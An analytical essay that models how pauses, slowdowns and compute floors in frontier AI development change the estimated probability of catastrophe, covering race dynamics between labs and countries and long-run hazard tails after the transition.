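In the comments on the post, the best candidate for an example of catching up after a pause is warships. Treaties restricted navies between the world wars, and the United States seems to have caught up rapidly afterwards, judging by figures for total tonnage from 1865 to 2011. Italy possibly did too, but the other great powers show no such pattern. Because the catching up coincided with rearmament for a world war, it is hard to tell how much was due to pent-up capacity rather than fear.

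This weakens the claim that a jump is certain, but it provides little evidence about how likely one is. AI Impacts doubts that a good comparison exists, because few technologies have had an input like training compute that grew steadily until something outside the industry stopped its use.

Jumps do happen when the ingredients for a technology are already in place. Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026) gives the example of the World Wide Web, which quickly became a household name because homes and offices already had computers, many of them connected to modems or networks. Nobody had paused the web, but a pause in AI could create the same conditions, with large data centres already built and untested ideas to try in them.

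How much hardware accumulates during a pause depends on how much investors keep building while it cannot be used for training. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* gives lead times of four to five years for Meta's Hyperion data centre and about two years for both Crusoe's expansion in Abilene, Texas, and a major upgrade of a chip factory. Developers therefore could not get a jump in computing power by starting new construction in the months after a pause. But a one-year pause would barely slow the arrival of data centres already under construction, so Gan's assumption that computing power keeps doubling seems reasonable for a pause of that length. It is more doubtful for a five-year pause, because investors might stop funding new sites if they did not know when the ban would end. Their main reason to continue would be demand from customers.

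It is harder to judge how much algorithms would improve during a pause. Researchers can work out ideas on paper or in small experiments, and the ideas need no construction time once the pause ends. A pause that limited only large training runs would therefore let more algorithmic overhang build up than one that also limited research.

AI progress can also jump without a pause. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds that progress has sped up on three of four measures. The best fit is a one-off jump when reasoning models appeared, followed by a trend two to three times as fast. A fair analysis would compare a jump after a pause with the jumps that would have happened anyway, and the same speed limit would be useful against both.

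### Slowing down instead of stopping

A pause adds time at one level of capability, while a slowdown spreads the added time over many levels. The choice between them makes a large difference if safety research is weak. Gan compares a one-year pause with two kinds of slowdown proposed by the AI Futures Project, each adjusted so that no level of capability arrives more than about a year late.

Compute floors reserve minimum shares of computing power for customers and for safety research. In Gan's version, safety research gets 25 percent and capability research falls from 50 to 7.7 percent. With the same total computing power, capability research then runs at about 40 percent of its full speed, and the takeoff takes 30 months. The other rule, a lag on research models, makes developers do capability research with older AI models, which are 21 months old in the main scenario. This slows developers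 most late in the takeoff, when the most advanced models have recently improved fastest.

The table shows the change in the probability of catastrophe, in percentage points, from 75 percent at full speed. In the first column, the pause comes at the start. In the other two, it comes on its best date, and the freed computing power goes to safety research.

| | Safety research achieves nothing | A quarter as productive as in the main scenario | Main scenario |
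|---|---|---|---|
| 12-month pause | −4.7 | −20.8 | −54.8 |
| Compute floors | +5.4 | −15.3 | −58.6 |
| Lag on research models | +16.8 | +12.1 | −6.8 |

In the first column, the results depend only on where the extra time falls. The pause adds time where the state hazard is lowest and then shortens the dangerous part of the climb. The floors add time at every level, and the lag adds it mostly near the top, where each month is most dangerous. Gan proves that when safety research achieves nothing, any constant cut in the research share raises the total probability of catastrophe, as long as some levels carry a state hazard. If ζ were well above 1 rather than equal to 1, slower steps would be safer, and a slowdown could lower the total even without safety research.

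When research is productive, the floors do slightly better than the pause. They keep safety research at five times its usual share for 30 months, and by the end this has produced as much knowledge as about 48 months at the normal rate. The pause produces about 37 months' worth, because its extra effort lasts only a year and a faster climb follows. The floors are therefore the better choice only for a regulator who trusts that safety research works. The lag is worse than both in every column.

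Unlike any of these, a permanent stop keeps the world from ever reaching the later steps. Trammell and Aschenbrenner note that this makes stopping altogether the safest course in their model of transition risk when ζ is above zero. The same reasoning doesn't support a slowdown, because the world would still reach all of those steps eventually.

### Other ways a pause can backfire

Bostrom lists more than a dozen ways a pause, or a campaign for one, could do harm. Several would raise the hazard after development resumes, and each changes a different quantity in the model.

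| Way a pause could backfire | What changes |
|---|---|
| Computing power and algorithms accumulate | The pace v rises |
| People miss the chance to adapt to weaker systems | Less safety knowledge Z at each level |
| Dangerous models become able to run on consumer hardware | h(F) rises, because nobody can control who runs them |
| An exemption for national security moves the work to the military | h(F) rises through destructive uses, and m may fall if alignment work is less competent |
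| Work moves to less scrupulous developers or states | h(F) and k(F) rise |
| Regulation produces paperwork instead of safety | m falls |
| AI companies close ranks and safety researchers lose funding | m falls |
| Competition between states intensifies | v rises, and m falls if the race draws resources away from safety |
| The pause comes too early and discredits later ones | The later hazard loses the reduction that a second pause would have brought |

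Other items on the list affect different terms in the calculation. Longer exposure to existing AI adds to E, the hazard during the pause, and a recession that makes countries more hostile adds to the danger from war. If a temporary pause becomes a permanent ban, it removes the later hazard from AI and the benefits of AI, and leaves other dangers that advanced AI might have reduced.

Bostrom lists these outcomes as warnings and does not say how likely they are, so the list is not an estimate that r exceeds 1. Some of the outcomes depend on how governments design the pause. Limiting the speed of development after the pause addresses the extra pace, and requiring that freed computing power go to safety research protects m. Consumer hardware is harder to deal with because governments cannot easily recall chips that people already own, and the problem grows as the pause gets longer.

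The effects multiply. If safety research during a pause cuts the later hazard by 40 percent, but a shift to military development makes every level of capability 50 percent more dangerous, r is 0.6 × 1.5 = 0.9, leaving only a 10 percent reduction. If the shift makes every level 70 percent more dangerous, r is 1.02, and the pause raises the total probability of catastrophe even before counting the risk during the pause itself.

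## Pauses that only some developers observe

The calculations so far treat AI development as a single project, but several companies and at least two countries build frontier systems, and some may continue while others pause. A catastrophe caused by any one developer harms everyone, so their hazards add, just as the hazards of successive periods do. A pause by one developer directly lowers only that developer's hazard, and it may raise or lower the hazards from the others.

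### Two developers

Suppose two developers each contribute 0.25 to the future cumulative hazard. The total is 0.5, as in the running example, so the eventual probability of catastrophe is 39.3 percent. One developer then pauses to work on safety, which halves its later hazard to 0.125. For simplicity, we ignore the hazard during the pause.

| Rival's later hazard | Total H | Probability of catastrophe |
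|---|---|---|
| Unchanged, at 0.25 | 0.375 | 31.3% |
| Up by half, to 0.375 | 0.5 | 39.3% |
| Up by 80 percent, to 0.45 | 0.575 | 43.7% |

In general, let A₁ be the hazard ahead for the developer that pauses and A₂ the hazard ahead for its rivals, with multipliers r₁ and r₂. Then

change in H = (r₂ − 1)A₂ − (1 − r₁)A₁,

and the pause lowers the total if r₂ is below 1 + (1 − r₁)A₁/A₂. A small developer has less room for error. If it accounts for only 0.1 of the 0.5, halving its hazard saves 0.05, and a rise of 12.5 percent among its rivals cancels the gain. Even a pause that made the developer's own work perfectly safe would leave the rivals' hazard, which in the two-developer example means a 22.1 percent chance of catastrophe.

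The rivals' hazard might rise if they hire the paused developer's staff, win its customers or attract its investors, and then advance with less time for safety research. It might fall if the paused developer shares its safety findings, or if the rivals had been copying its advances.

The closest real case is too small to show either effect. In November 2026 Anthropic announced that it would delay pretraining (the first main stage of training) for its next model by six weeks while other research continued. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, reports the AI Futures Project's estimate that this postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. Lifland thinks the estimate is slightly too low. At the learning rate that Gan fits to the 18-month takeoff scenario, a few extra days of safety research would lower Anthropic's later hazard by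 about 0.7 percent. If Anthropic were one of three equally dangerous companies, the industry's hazard would fall by about 0.2 percent.

### One lab's restraint and a common rule

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan calculates how profit-seeking labs would respond to a rival's restraint. Three labs follow the takeoff scenario, each with its own computing power. Each lab devotes a constant share of that power, which it chooses, to capability research, devotes 5 percent to safety and uses the rest to serve customers. At equal speeds, each lab contributes a third of the industry's hazard, and a catastrophe at any of them destroys all three businesses. If there is no catastrophe, every lab keeps its business, and one also wins a commercial prize worth three times as much. A lab that finishes a year ahead of two rivals who tie has a 55 percent chance of winning the prize,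 compared with one in three if all three finish together.

A lab that slows down alone waits longer for its profits and falls behind its competitors, but reduces only the third of the hazard that it contributes. In Gan's calibration, it accepts another month of delay only if the same delay at every lab would cut the industry's cumulative hazard by at least 0.083. Under a common rule that maximised their joint profits, the labs would accept the extra month for a cut of 0.0025.

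The labs therefore race, putting 50 percent of their computing power into capability research, and the probability of catastrophe is 75 percent. The common rule would cut that share to 0.06 percent, lengthen the takeoff from 18 to 69 months and lower the probability to 6 percent. If the rule could delay the takeoff by at most a year, it could lower the probability only to 47 percent. Gan chose the strength of the contest so that the labs would race at 50 percent, so the race is an assumption of the model, not a prediction. The model's contribution is an estimate of how the other two labs respond when one holds back.

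| Restrained lab's research share | Rivals' research share | Catastrophe if one lab holds back | Catastrophe if all labs follow the same limit | One lab's part of the common rule's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.06% | 35% | 57% | 6% | 27% |
| 5% | 44% | 65% | 40% | 28% |
| 10% | 46% | 68% | 52% | 30% |

In the top row, the rivals slow down from 50 to 35 percent, which lowers the risk a little. If they had stayed at 50 percent, the probability of catastrophe would have been about 61 percent, so 14 of the 18 percentage points of reduction come from the restrained lab's own systems. Restraint by one lab reduces cumulative hazard about 41 percent as much as the common rule does.

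The rivals might not slow down. When one lab drops back, the others become more likely to win the prize. That gives them more to lose in a catastrophe, and so a reason for caution, but an extra month's lead may also raise their odds of winning by more than it did before. For small amounts of restraint, Gan finds that three labs slow down if the prize is worth more than three times the business each keeps whether or not it wins, and speed up if it is worth less. In the main scenario, the prize is worth exactly three times that business.

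The model also holds each lab's computing power fixed, so chips, staff and money cannot move from the restrained lab to its rivals, which is the response that critics of a one-sided pause fear most. If these resources did move, the 57 percent could be too low.

Safety findings can spread too, but competition offsets some of their benefit. If safety research became 25 percent more productive at every lab and the labs kept their old speed, the probability of catastrophe would fall from 75 to 63 percent. In Gan's model, the labs respond by raising their research share to 61 percent, so the probability falls only to 66 percent.

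The same effect makes safety commitments less effective when nothing limits the speed of development. In September 2026, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement on safety controls and audits that does not address the pace of development. In Gan's model, if every lab raises its safety share from 5 to 25 percent, the probability of catastrophe falls to 53.6 percent when each lab chooses its own speed, and to 4.1 percent when the labs also follow a common rule on speed.

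The number of labs still racing also affects the risk. With two labs instead of three, each puts 11 percent of its computing power into capability research, and the probability of catastrophe is 53 percent. With four, the share reaches its maximum of 95 percent and the probability is 81 percent. The industry's total hazard at any given speed is the same in each case, so the differences come from competition alone.

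Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) reach a similar conclusion in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, using a model in which firms divide scarce resources between speed and safety. In their model, once the number of firms passes a critical level, all of them race even though each expects to be worse off if it reaches AGI. Splitting a fixed pool of industry resources among more firms also shifts resources from safety to speed. A pause that permanently took one company out of the race might therefore make the others more careful, whereas one that let several newcomers in would do the opposite.

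All of Gan's figures depend on the 75 percent starting point. If racing carried a 25 percent probability of catastrophe instead, a common rule would lower it to 3.8 percent, so restraint of any kind could reduce it by far fewer percentage points.

### When only the leading country pauses

A rule that covers every developer in one country does not bind foreign developers. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan adds a second country that starts six months behind the leader and races throughout. It advances through its own research and by copying the leader, closing 10.6 percent of the capability gap each month. Copying supplies 81 percent of its progress at the start but fades as the gap closes, which is why catching up takes 12 months in the earlier example. The follower's systems become dangerous once they reach the start of the takeoff scenario, and its safety knowledge grows at half the leader's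 normal rate.

The table splits the total probability according to where the first catastrophe starts. The columns for this split assume that the danger ends when either country completes its takeoff, for example because the finished system can protect against the other country's. The last column drops that assumption and lets the follower finish its takeoff too.

| What the leader does | Catastrophe, total | Starting with the leader | Starting with the follower | Total if both countries finish |
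|---|---|---|---|---|
| Races at full speed | 80% | 67% | 13% | 99% |
| Pauses for 12 months at the start and works on safety | 29% | 19% | 10% | 94% |
| Sets compute floors, with 5% for capability research | 41% | 11% | 31% | 86% |
| Does research with older AI models | 87% | 51% | 36% | 97% |
| Caps its monthly hazard | 97% | 49% | 47% | 99% |

Judging by the totals, a one-sided pause at the start of this scenario lowers the follower's cumulative hazard from about 0.2 to about 0.1. One reason is that the follower mostly copies the leader and has less to copy during the pause. The result would be less favourable if the follower relied on its own research.

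The cap on monthly hazard has the opposite effect. It lowers the leader's probability of causing a catastrophe from 75 to 65 percent. But it also slows the leader late in the takeoff, when both countries' systems are already very capable, which gives the follower time to nearly catch up. The follower's cumulative hazard grows roughly tenfold, to about 2.5, which far outweighs the reduction in the leader's hazard. In the two-developer example, the rise was 80 percent.

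The follower also changes how slowly the leader should go. The common rule that cuts the research share to 0.06 percent, which looked best for one country, lets the follower overtake after about 13.6 months. To stay ahead until the end, the leader has to spend at least 0.85 percent on capability research. At that minimum, the total probability of catastrophe is 72 percent, and a catastrophe is more than four times as likely to start with the follower as with the leader. With safety research kept at 5 percent, the best constant share for capability research is about 2.5 percent, which gives a total probability of 57 percent. A lower share makes the leader safer but gives the follower too much time at dangerous levels of capability.

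In the main scenario, a leader that wants to stay in front can pause for at most 12 months. If better security halved the rate of copying, the leader could pause for 15.2 months, and the total probability of catastrophe would fall from 29 to 18 percent. Lifland argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the United States' lead over China, and so probably requires international coordination.

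### When both countries pause

If both countries pause for 12 months, the total probability of catastrophe in Gan's main scenario is 27 percent, only slightly lower than the 29 percent when only the leader pauses. But a mutual pause can last longer without the leader being overtaken. The total falls to 7 percent with a 24-month mutual pause and 2.3 percent with a 36-month one, if both countries comply and the first to finish ends the danger.

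The leader gains more from the pause than the follower does. The leader moves its computing from capabilities to safety research, while the follower continues to learn at half the leader's normal rate. By Gan's formulas, after 36 months each later stage of the leader's development is about 800 times less dangerous, but each later stage of the follower's is only about five times less dangerous. A factor of 800 is hard to believe, but a country that learns much more slowly will still account for a growing share of the remaining hazard as the pause gets longer.

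How much this matters depends on how long the follower keeps developing after the pause. In the main scenario, computing power accumulated during the 36-month pause lets the leader finish only 3.6 months after the pause ends. The follower therefore has little time to become dangerous, and if it had the leader's safety knowledge, the total probability of catastrophe would fall only from 2.3 to 1.6 percent. Most of that 1.6 percent comes from holding the leader's existing system during the pause.

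Gan repeats the calculation for a slower takeoff, which would last 36 months at full speed. The same mutual pause then leaves a 10.3 percent chance of catastrophe, with 8.9 percentage points coming from the follower. The leader now needs about 11 months to finish after the pause, so the follower advances further with its weaker safety knowledge. If the follower matches the leader's safety knowledge, the total falls to 1.5 percent.

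The follower's safety matters even more if the leader's success does not protect the world from the follower's systems. In the main scenario, a 24-month mutual pause then leaves a 79 percent chance of catastrophe instead of 7 percent. For the 12-month pause by the leader alone, the 94 percent in the table falls to 62 percent if the follower's safety research is as productive as the leader's normally is. It falls to 47 percent if the follower continues its slower research but also adopts half of the leader's safety progress. A pausing country could therefore reduce the total probability of catastrophe by sharing its safety findings, provided they do not also help its rival build stronger systems.

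### When rivals can sustain a slower pace

These calculations assume that both countries keep to the pause. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models when two firms would hold back without a government forcing them to. Each firm chooses a speed between zero (pausing) and one (racing). A safety threshold, which represents the state of alignment research and society's preparations, rises at a fixed speed g between zero and one. The hazard is zero while the more advanced firm is at or below the threshold, and jumps or rises once that firm goes above it.

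The firms' hazards do not add in this model. A pause by the firm that is behind changes nothing, and a pause by the leader helps only until its rival overtakes it. Gan's two-country scenario does add the hazards, but it is still similar because they rise so steeply with capability that a follower contributes little until it is near the frontier.

A firm's profits grow at rate α with its own capability and shrink at rate β with its rival's, where α is larger than β. Whether the firms race depends on the effective hazard, which is the constant rate at which racing from the threshold would be worth as much to them as it is under the actual, changing hazard.

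- Below (1 − g)(α − β), racing is an equilibrium and permanent restraint is not. This cutoff is the extra profit growth that both firms get when they race together instead of keeping pace with safety.
- Between (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α, both racing and restraint are equilibria.
- Above (1 − g)α, restraint is an equilibrium and racing everywhere is not, because a leader would gain by slowing down even against a rival that always races.

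Fudenberg and Koh give an example with α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, so the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1. The effective hazard is 0.9, which lies between them, so both outcomes are possible. If the rival keeps racing, a leader that slows down earns 0.3396 per unit of its initial profit, and one that races too earns 0.3448. The leader therefore slows down only if it expects the rival to do the same.

Two firms that start at the threshold and keep pace with safety have a cumulative hazard of zero, so P is 0. If they race for ever, they move further and further above the threshold, the cumulative hazard grows without limit, and P is 100 percent. The technology and profits are the same in both cases, and the outcome depends on what each firm expects of the other. A real industry is unlikely to be this clear-cut, because in the model development never ends and there is no danger below the threshold.

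The firms can sustain restraint more easily when the danger is greater, safety work progresses faster, or they are more patient. A modest hazard can lead to a worse outcome than a severe one because it gives the firms too little reason to stop. In the model, the firms consider only their own lost profits. They would hold back more readily if they also counted the harm to everyone else. In the two-country model of *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), a mutual pause is easier to sustain when the winner's advantage is smaller or when there is moderate uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible.

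Restraint is harder to sustain when progress is hidden. If a firm's new capabilities become visible only after a delay L, it can break away and build a lead of (1 − g)L before its rival responds. When the effective hazard lies between the two cutoffs and the hazard can never exceed (1 − g)α, restraint lasts only if L is short enough.

Restraint may also fail if it comes too late. Firms that are a distance D above the threshold have to pause for D/g before safety catches up, and their existing systems remain dangerous while they wait. If the hazard is κD, where κ is a constant, the exposure during the wait is

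E = κD²/(2g),

so twice the distance means four times the exposure. Beyond a certain distance, Fudenberg and Koh find that firms with equal capabilities prefer to keep racing, because waiting would cost them too much growth and expose them to too much danger before they reached safety.

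## Danger that continues after the transition

Most of the calculations so far cover only the danger up to the end of the transition to very capable AI. Gan gives a possible reason for stopping there, which is that a human-controlled AI that outperforms the best human experts could help to align its successors. But people would go on running such systems, building new ones and inventing other dangerous technologies. The danger from these activities forms a tail on the hazard curve. A pause that makes the transition safer may have no effect on the danger in the tail, or it may lower that danger by more than it lowers the danger of the transition.

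### A hazard that never reaches zero

Suppose the hazard in the running example drops to 0.001 a year after the ten years of development, instead of to zero, and stays there. An eventual catastrophe is then certain, as it is under any constant hazard above zero. Making the ten years of development safer cannot change this, because it removes only a finite part of the infinite area under the hazard curve. Comparing E with (1 − r)A no longer works either, since A is infinite.

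A pause can still change how long humanity survives. The average survival time is the area under the survival curve, which is about 614 years without a pause. A five-year pause that has a hazard of 0.002 a year and halves the hazard of development raises the average to about 785 years. If the same pause instead leaves the hazard of development unchanged but halves the floor to 0.0005 a year, the average is about 1,214 years.

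The philosopher David Thorstad finds a similar difference in *High risk, low reward*, a paper on the value of reducing existential risk. In its simplest model, every century carries the same risk and has the same value if humanity survives it. At a risk of 20 percent a century, the future has an expected value of four centuries. Halving the risk in the present century alone adds half a century, while halving it in every century adds five centuries.

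### How fast the hazard has to fall

Long-term survival therefore requires a tail with a finite area. Suppose the tail hazard starts at c a year and falls as

λ(t) = c × (1 + t/τ)^(−κ),

where t is the time since the transition and τ (tau) sets how long the fall takes to get going. If κ (kappa) is above 1, the total area is cτ/(κ − 1). If κ = 1, the area up to time t is cτ × ln(1 + t/τ), which grows without limit. The table gives the probability of catastrophe from the tail alone when c is 0.01 a year and τ is 100 years.

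| κ | Within 100 years | Within 1,000 years | Within 10,000 years | Ever |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.0% | 90.9% | 99.0% | 100% |
| 1.1 | 48.8% | 88.1% | 97.5% | 99.995% |
| 1.5 | 44.3% | 75.3% | 83.5% | 86.5% |
| 2 | 39.3% | 59.7% | 62.8% | 63.2% |

A finite area therefore doesn't make survival likely. At κ = 1.1 the area is finite, but humanity's chance of surviving the tail is about 1 in 22,000. The curves in the first two rows also stay close together for a thousand years, so even people who could measure the hazard directly would struggle to tell which one they were on.

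A hazard that declines exponentially has a finite area under its curve, equal to the starting hazard divided by the rate of decline. A hazard that starts at 0.01 a year and falls by 1 percent a year has a total area of 1, the same as the last row of the table.

### A transition followed by a tail

Take a transition with a cumulative hazard of 0.5, as in the running example, and add a tail of 1.0. The total is 1.5, and the eventual probability of catastrophe is 77.7 percent. Leaving aside the hazard during the pause itself, a pause could have any of these effects:

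| Effect of the pause | Transition | Tail | Total H | Catastrophe ever |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 77.7% |
| Halves the transition hazard | 0.25 | 1.0 | 1.25 | 71.3% |
| Halves the tail | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 63.2% |
| Halves both | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 52.8% |

Over the transition alone, the pause in the second row cuts the risk from 39.3 to 22.1 percent, or about 17 percentage points. With the tail included, the same pause cuts it by about 6 points. A pause that made the transition perfectly safe would still leave a 63.2 percent chance of catastrophe, the same as halving the tail without making the transition any safer.

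The multiplier r must cover all the danger after the pause, so in the second row it is 1.25/1.5, or about 0.83, even though the transition became half as dangerous. Estimates of what a pause achieves usually cover only the transition, because researchers can picture that part. Using such an estimate for r assumes that the pause reduces the danger after the transition by the same proportion.

### When richer people buy more safety

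Trammell and Aschenbrenner offer an economic reason to expect a finite tail. As people get richer, extra consumption matters less to them and they have more to lose, so they will spend more on safety. In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model, the hazard rises and then falls as technology advances. They call this an "existential risk Kuznets curve", after a similar pattern that some economists see in pollution.

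With F again for the level of technology, let F also be the most that people could consume. A planner chooses the fraction x that they do consume and gives up the rest for safety, for example by banning risky production methods or paying for pandemic detection. The hazard rate is

λ = c × F^α × x^β,

where c is a constant, α measures how strongly technology raises the danger, and β how strongly sacrifices reduce it. The model assumes that β is larger than α. This means that people could make the world safer by holding their consumption steady and spending all further growth on safety. If they could not, growth would never make survival possible.

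At first the planner sacrifices nothing, and the hazard rises with technology. Later the planner sets x so that the benefit of consuming 1 percent more equals the damage from the extra danger. This damage is proportional to the hazard rate times the value of the future. What happens next depends on γ, the curvature of the utility function, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value.

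- If γ is above 1, the benefit of consuming 1 percent more shrinks as people get richer, while the value of the future approaches a ceiling. The planner therefore keeps lowering the hazard. It falls exponentially in the long run, and the tail is finite.
- If γ equals 1, that benefit stays constant while the value of the future grows in proportion to time. The hazard falls like 1/t, which is too slow.
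- If γ is below 1, the benefit and the value of the future grow at the same rate, so the hazard settles at a floor above zero.

Long-term survival is possible in this model only if γ is above 1. In their simulation, Trammell and Aschenbrenner use 1.5, a central estimate from macroeconomics.

In the model, more than nine tenths of the cumulative hazard still ahead comes after the annual hazard peaks. Today's hazard of about 0.1 percent a year rises to about 0.18 percent over the next 25 years, then takes roughly a century to return to its present level. Its long-run rate of decline is only 0.4 percent a year. Three centuries after the peak, people give up about 97 percent of their potential consumption for safety, though they still consume about ten times as much as they did at the peak.

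A pause in all technology adds time at the present level of danger and also postpones the time when people can afford these sacrifices. If growth then resumes at its earlier rate, the tail starts later but remains finite. Permanently slower growth could make it infinite. If technology grew only as a power of time, t^k, the hazard would also fall as a power of time, and with the simulation's parameters the tail would be finite only if k were above 5. In this model, a pause that left a lasting habit of blocking new technology would therefore be much worse than one that ended completely.

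The argument also assumes a planner who always chooses the best policy. Trammell and Aschenbrenner acknowledge that bad policy could weaken or reverse their result, though they think slower technology would lower the total risk only if the failure were severe and lasting. There are reasons to expect such a failure. A lecture published by the Australian Treasury (2026) argues that markets and governments are likely to underinvest in preventing extinction, because much of the benefit goes to other countries and later generations. A commenter on *Existential Risk and Economic Growth* adds that countries may build dangerous technology because they fear conquest, however rich they are. Similarly, greater wealth would not by itself remove the fear of losing that drives the racing labs and countries in the previous section.

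### Will the dangerous period end?

The astronomer Carl Sagan described a "time of perils" in which a civilisation has the power to destroy itself but has not yet learned to control that power. Many people who worry about existential risk believe that humanity is in such a period and will be much safer if it gets through. Thorstad doubts this, and argues that even if the period does end, preventing a catastrophe now has enormous value only if the period is short and the risk afterwards is very low.

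Thorstad assumes that the risk is 20 percent a century during the dangerous period and that some action cuts this century's risk by a tenth. If the period lasts two centuries and the later risk is 0.1 percent a century, the action is worth 16 times the value of the present century. That falls to 1.6 times if the later risk is 1 percent, and to 0.4 times if the later risk stays at 0.1 percent but the dangerous period lasts twenty centuries. Similarly, a person who faces a 20 percent chance of death each day has good reason to spend heavily on surviving if the danger lasts a weekend, but will almost certainly die anyway if it lasts a year.

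Thorstad's first reason to doubt that risk will fall sharply is that today's high risk is usually blamed on new technology. If new technology has made the world dangerous, the more powerful technology of later centuries should make it more so. Sagan and Ord hope that humanity will grow wiser, but Thorstad finds too little detail in this hope to explain a fall in risk of several orders of magnitude. International unity, for example, would have a limited effect, because a country with 5 percent of the world's people would have at most twenty times as much reason to prevent a global catastrophe if it acted for everyone. More patient governments would help too, but voters may reject a government that is much more patient than they are.

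Thorstad considers the Kuznets curve one of the best arguments on the other side, but criticises an earlier version in which consumption causes the danger. AI and engineered pandemics become more dangerous as technology advances, even if nobody consumes more. Safety technology can also be dangerous. A system that could deflect an asteroid away from Earth could also steer one towards it, and some people who worry about existential risk think developing it would do more harm than good.

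Trammell and Aschenbrenner consider their newer model robust to this criticism, and it does answer the first part, because technology now raises the hazard directly. The asteroid example is harder to answer because it challenges the model's assumption that β exceeds α, meaning that sacrifices can outpace the dangers of technology. This assumption may hold for some technologies and fail for others. Since hazards add, a single technology with a hazard that never falls below some positive floor makes the whole tail infinite. *Space settlement and the time of perils*, an online reply to Thorstad, accepts that all the risks would have to fall, not just some of them.

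AI might be able to reduce all these dangers, but Thorstad sets that possibility aside as too large a topic for the paper. Another reply, *Extinction risk and longtermism*, argues that humanity faces the risk from superintelligence only once. If humanity survives its arrival, or if superintelligence is impossible, superintelligence will not destroy humanity. On this view, humanity has a decent chance of surviving AI in the long run. A benign superintelligence in sole control of the world might then permanently suppress the other dangers, and settling space might also reduce them.

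Under the single-trial argument, AI carries a step hazard at the transition and no tail of risk afterward. That could be true if the first superintelligence quickly secures the world. It is less convincing if many developers build such systems, since each new system would be another trial. But a single system strong enough to suppress every other danger permanently would be almost impossible to replace if its goals turned out to be slightly wrong, so relying on one makes it even more important to get the transition right.

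A pause can be worth considering even without confidence that the dangerous period will end. Suppose there is a 20 percent chance that the total hazard is 1.5, as in the earlier example, and an 80 percent chance that a permanent floor on the hazard rate makes catastrophe certain. The chance of long-term survival is then 4.5 percent, and a pause that halves both the transition hazard and the finite tail raises it to 9.4 percent. Doubt about the tail makes the gain smaller in percentage points, but the pause still slightly more than doubles the chance of survival.

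### When a late pause becomes worthwhile

A tail also changes the best time to slow down. In two variants of the takeoff scenario, Gan lets danger continue after the final system is complete. The tail starts at a fraction η (eta) of that system's state hazard, w, and falls as safety research continues at its usual rate, σ (sigma) a month. Its area is therefore

ηw/σ.

In the first variant, η is 1, so completing the system ends the step hazard but leaves the state hazard unchanged. By Gan's formulas, about 83 percent of the cumulative hazard is in the tail. In the second variant, η is 0.067, and a quarter of the cumulative hazard is in the tail. The total probability of catastrophe at full speed remains 75 percent in both variants.

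The next table shows how many percentage points each policy takes off that probability. Each policy delays development by up to about a year, and the pauses are timed to lower the probability the most.

| Policy | Danger ends at completion | A quarter of the hazard in the tail | State hazard continues in full (η = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause, with freed computing power for safety research | 54.8 | 54.3 | 55.5 |
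| Pause, with all computing power for customers | 12.3 | 11.2 | 11.8 |
| Compute floors | 58.6 | 60.3 | 64.3 |
| Lag on research models | 6.8 | 12.4 | 29.8 |
| Cap on monthly hazard | 10.5 | 19.8 | 52.3 |

Adding a tail of danger after the transition barely changes the results for pauses, because the best pauses come before most of the danger, whether it falls in the takeoff or the tail. A tail matters more for the lag and the cap, which slow development mainly near the end. Safety knowledge gained in those last months reduces the hazard throughout the tail, whereas without a tail there would be little hazard left to reduce.

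The same reasoning applies to a pause just before the final system is complete. A month of pause is worth mA − w, where m is the rate of learning during the pause, and at this point the hazard still ahead, A, is just the tail. Substituting ηw/σ for A shows that the pause lowers the total if

η > σ/m.

If freed computing power goes to safety research, m is 2.16 times σ, so this last-minute pause helps only if η is above about 0.46, meaning that completing the system would cut the state hazard by less than about half. If completion would make the world much safer than that, the pause's benefit does not make up for the extra time the world spends in its most dangerous state.

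The two variants fall on opposite sides of this threshold. A 12-month pause just before completion lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75 to 56.5 percent at η = 1, but raises it to 96 percent at η = 0.067. If safety research only keeps its usual share of computing power, a pause at η = 1 has no effect, because a month of waiting is then equivalent to a month of the tail.

Even at η = 1, the late pause is much less effective than an early one. A 12-month pause at the start of the takeoff, followed by development at the old pace, leaves a 14 percent chance of catastrophe, because the knowledge gained during the pause lowers the risk in both the takeoff and the tail. A large tail gives developers who missed the chance to pause early a reason to pause late, but it does not justify waiting unless early knowledge fades or safety research becomes much more productive.

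Gan's tail is also much shorter than Trammell and Aschenbrenner's. Safety research removes 8.3 percent of the remaining hazard every month, so the hazard halves about every eight months and is mostly gone within two years. The variants therefore cover a dangerous aftermath to the takeoff but not a danger that lasts for centuries. If researchers ran out of useful ideas, the hazard would stop falling and stay at that level.

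### What a pause could leave behind

To reduce the tail, a pause has to produce something that lasts beyond the transition. How long it has to last depends on the tail's shape. In the example with κ = 2, half of the tail's area falls in the first century and five sixths in the first five centuries. An inspection system that halved the hazard for only a hundred years would remove 0.25 from the total, as much as halving the entire transition hazard. Thorstad accepts that institutions founded now might last for several centuries, but not that they or their successors would last for millions of years. Institutions that lasted several centuries could deal with most of this tail, but if the hazard had a permanent floor, they would only delay catastrophe.

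Safety methods may also last, though perhaps only in part. At Gan's fitted learning rate, a year of research at the start of the takeoff cuts later hazard by 64 percent. If half of that knowledge becomes useless during the takeoff, the reduction is only 40 percent. The variants hold capability constant after the takeoff, but if AI kept advancing, more of the knowledge would become useless. General methods, such as ways of checking what any AI system is trying to do, should therefore be worth more than fixes for a particular model.

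A pause could also make governments more patient. In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model, halving the rate at which the planner discounts the future lowers the long-run hazard by about 43 percent. Doubling the level of technology, which takes about 35 years, lowers it by only 13 percent, because the new technology is dangerous too. In their simulation, ten years without technological progress would add about 0.01 to the cumulative hazard, while halving the discount rate would remove very roughly 0.17. Thorstad mentions citizens' assemblies and commissioners for future generations as ways to make politics more patient. Neither could probably have so large an effect, but a much smaller one would offset the hazard added by ten years without progress.

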